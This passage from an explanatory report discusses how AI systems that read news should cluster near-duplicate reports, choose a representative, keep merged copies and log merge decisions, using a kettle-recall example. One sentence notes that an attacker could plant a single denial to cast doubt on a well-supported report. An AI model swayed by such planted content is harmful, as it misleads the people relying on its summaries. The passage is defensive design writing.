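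Showing both versions takes up more of the model's context window, and the model still has to weigh them properly. In Zahn and Chana's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered questions about 1,000 facts whose similarity to one another exceeded 0.95. This gives some reason for optimism about how accurately models read similar reports, although each question identified the exact fact needed. When documents conflicted, asking GPT-5.4 Mini for balance hardly reduced its disputed claims. An attacker could also plant a single denial to make a well-supported report look doubtful.

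### Choosing which report represents the cluster

If the model will read only one report per cluster, the choice should depend on where each report came from and whether a later version corrects it. NewsCatcher's *Articles deduplication* describes how a commercial news service chooses. The service compares each article with those of the past seven days and marks pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 as possible duplicates. It then compares them character by character, with thresholds of 0.97 for titles and 0.92 for the text. It returns the article from each group that scores highest on the credibility of the website, the reputation of the author and the time of publication.

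The character comparison separates rewritten articles from near-copies, but it is poor at catching small changes of fact. If the thresholds are shares of matching characters, two 3,000-character articles can differ by 240 characters and still count as duplicates, and 240 characters is enough for one article to deny what the other reports. The title "Nordhem recalls K20 kettles over burn risk" and the same title with "K30" differ in one character out of 42, a similarity of 0.976, so the service could treat the two recalls as one story if both fell within its seven-day window.

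Ranking by credibility makes it harder for an unknown website to represent a cluster, but it also favours a large outlet that got the details wrong over a small local newspaper that got them right. Publication time is also an ambiguous guide, because the earliest report is closest to the origin but a later one may contain a correction. Finke and Casper told their model to prefer the more recent or definitive version when one story supersedes another. This rule favours corrections, but a system that reads open websites would also need to check that the correction came from the original publisher or another reliable source.

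### Keeping merged reports

A system can repair a wrong merge only if it still has the reports it merged. *Deduplicate Articles*, an older guide to the NewsCatcher service, says that a search returns all articles unless the user excludes duplicates. Each article comes with a duplicate count and a group identifier, so a user can look up which articles the service grouped together.

Near-copies can also contain information together that no single copy has. *Epstein Files Engine* (2026) describes a tool for journalists searching the released Epstein documents. Sometimes the release contained the same page twice with different parts blacked out, and comparing the copies revealed names and details that one copy hid. These pairs were among the easiest to miss because their similarity was close to the threshold. The same form filled in on several dates turned out to be a series of records, much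 like Nordhem's two announcements.

Storage is usually a small burden compared with the time people need to review merges. *Deduplicating corpora* presents a tool for newspaper collections that limits this work. It removes identical texts automatically and shows only near-identical ones side by side for a person to decide. A service that receives 150,000 articles a day could have people review only a sample of merges, or only those most likely to affect a decision.

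The system also needs a record of why it merged two reports. MELD records every decision along with the checks that led to it. Lovén and colleagues warn that repeating the procedure later can give a different result, because the agent's stored knowledge may have changed. Separating the two Nordhem recalls doesn't correct a forecast the system has already made. The system also has to list the judgments that used each cluster, so it can rerun them if a merge turns out to be wrong.
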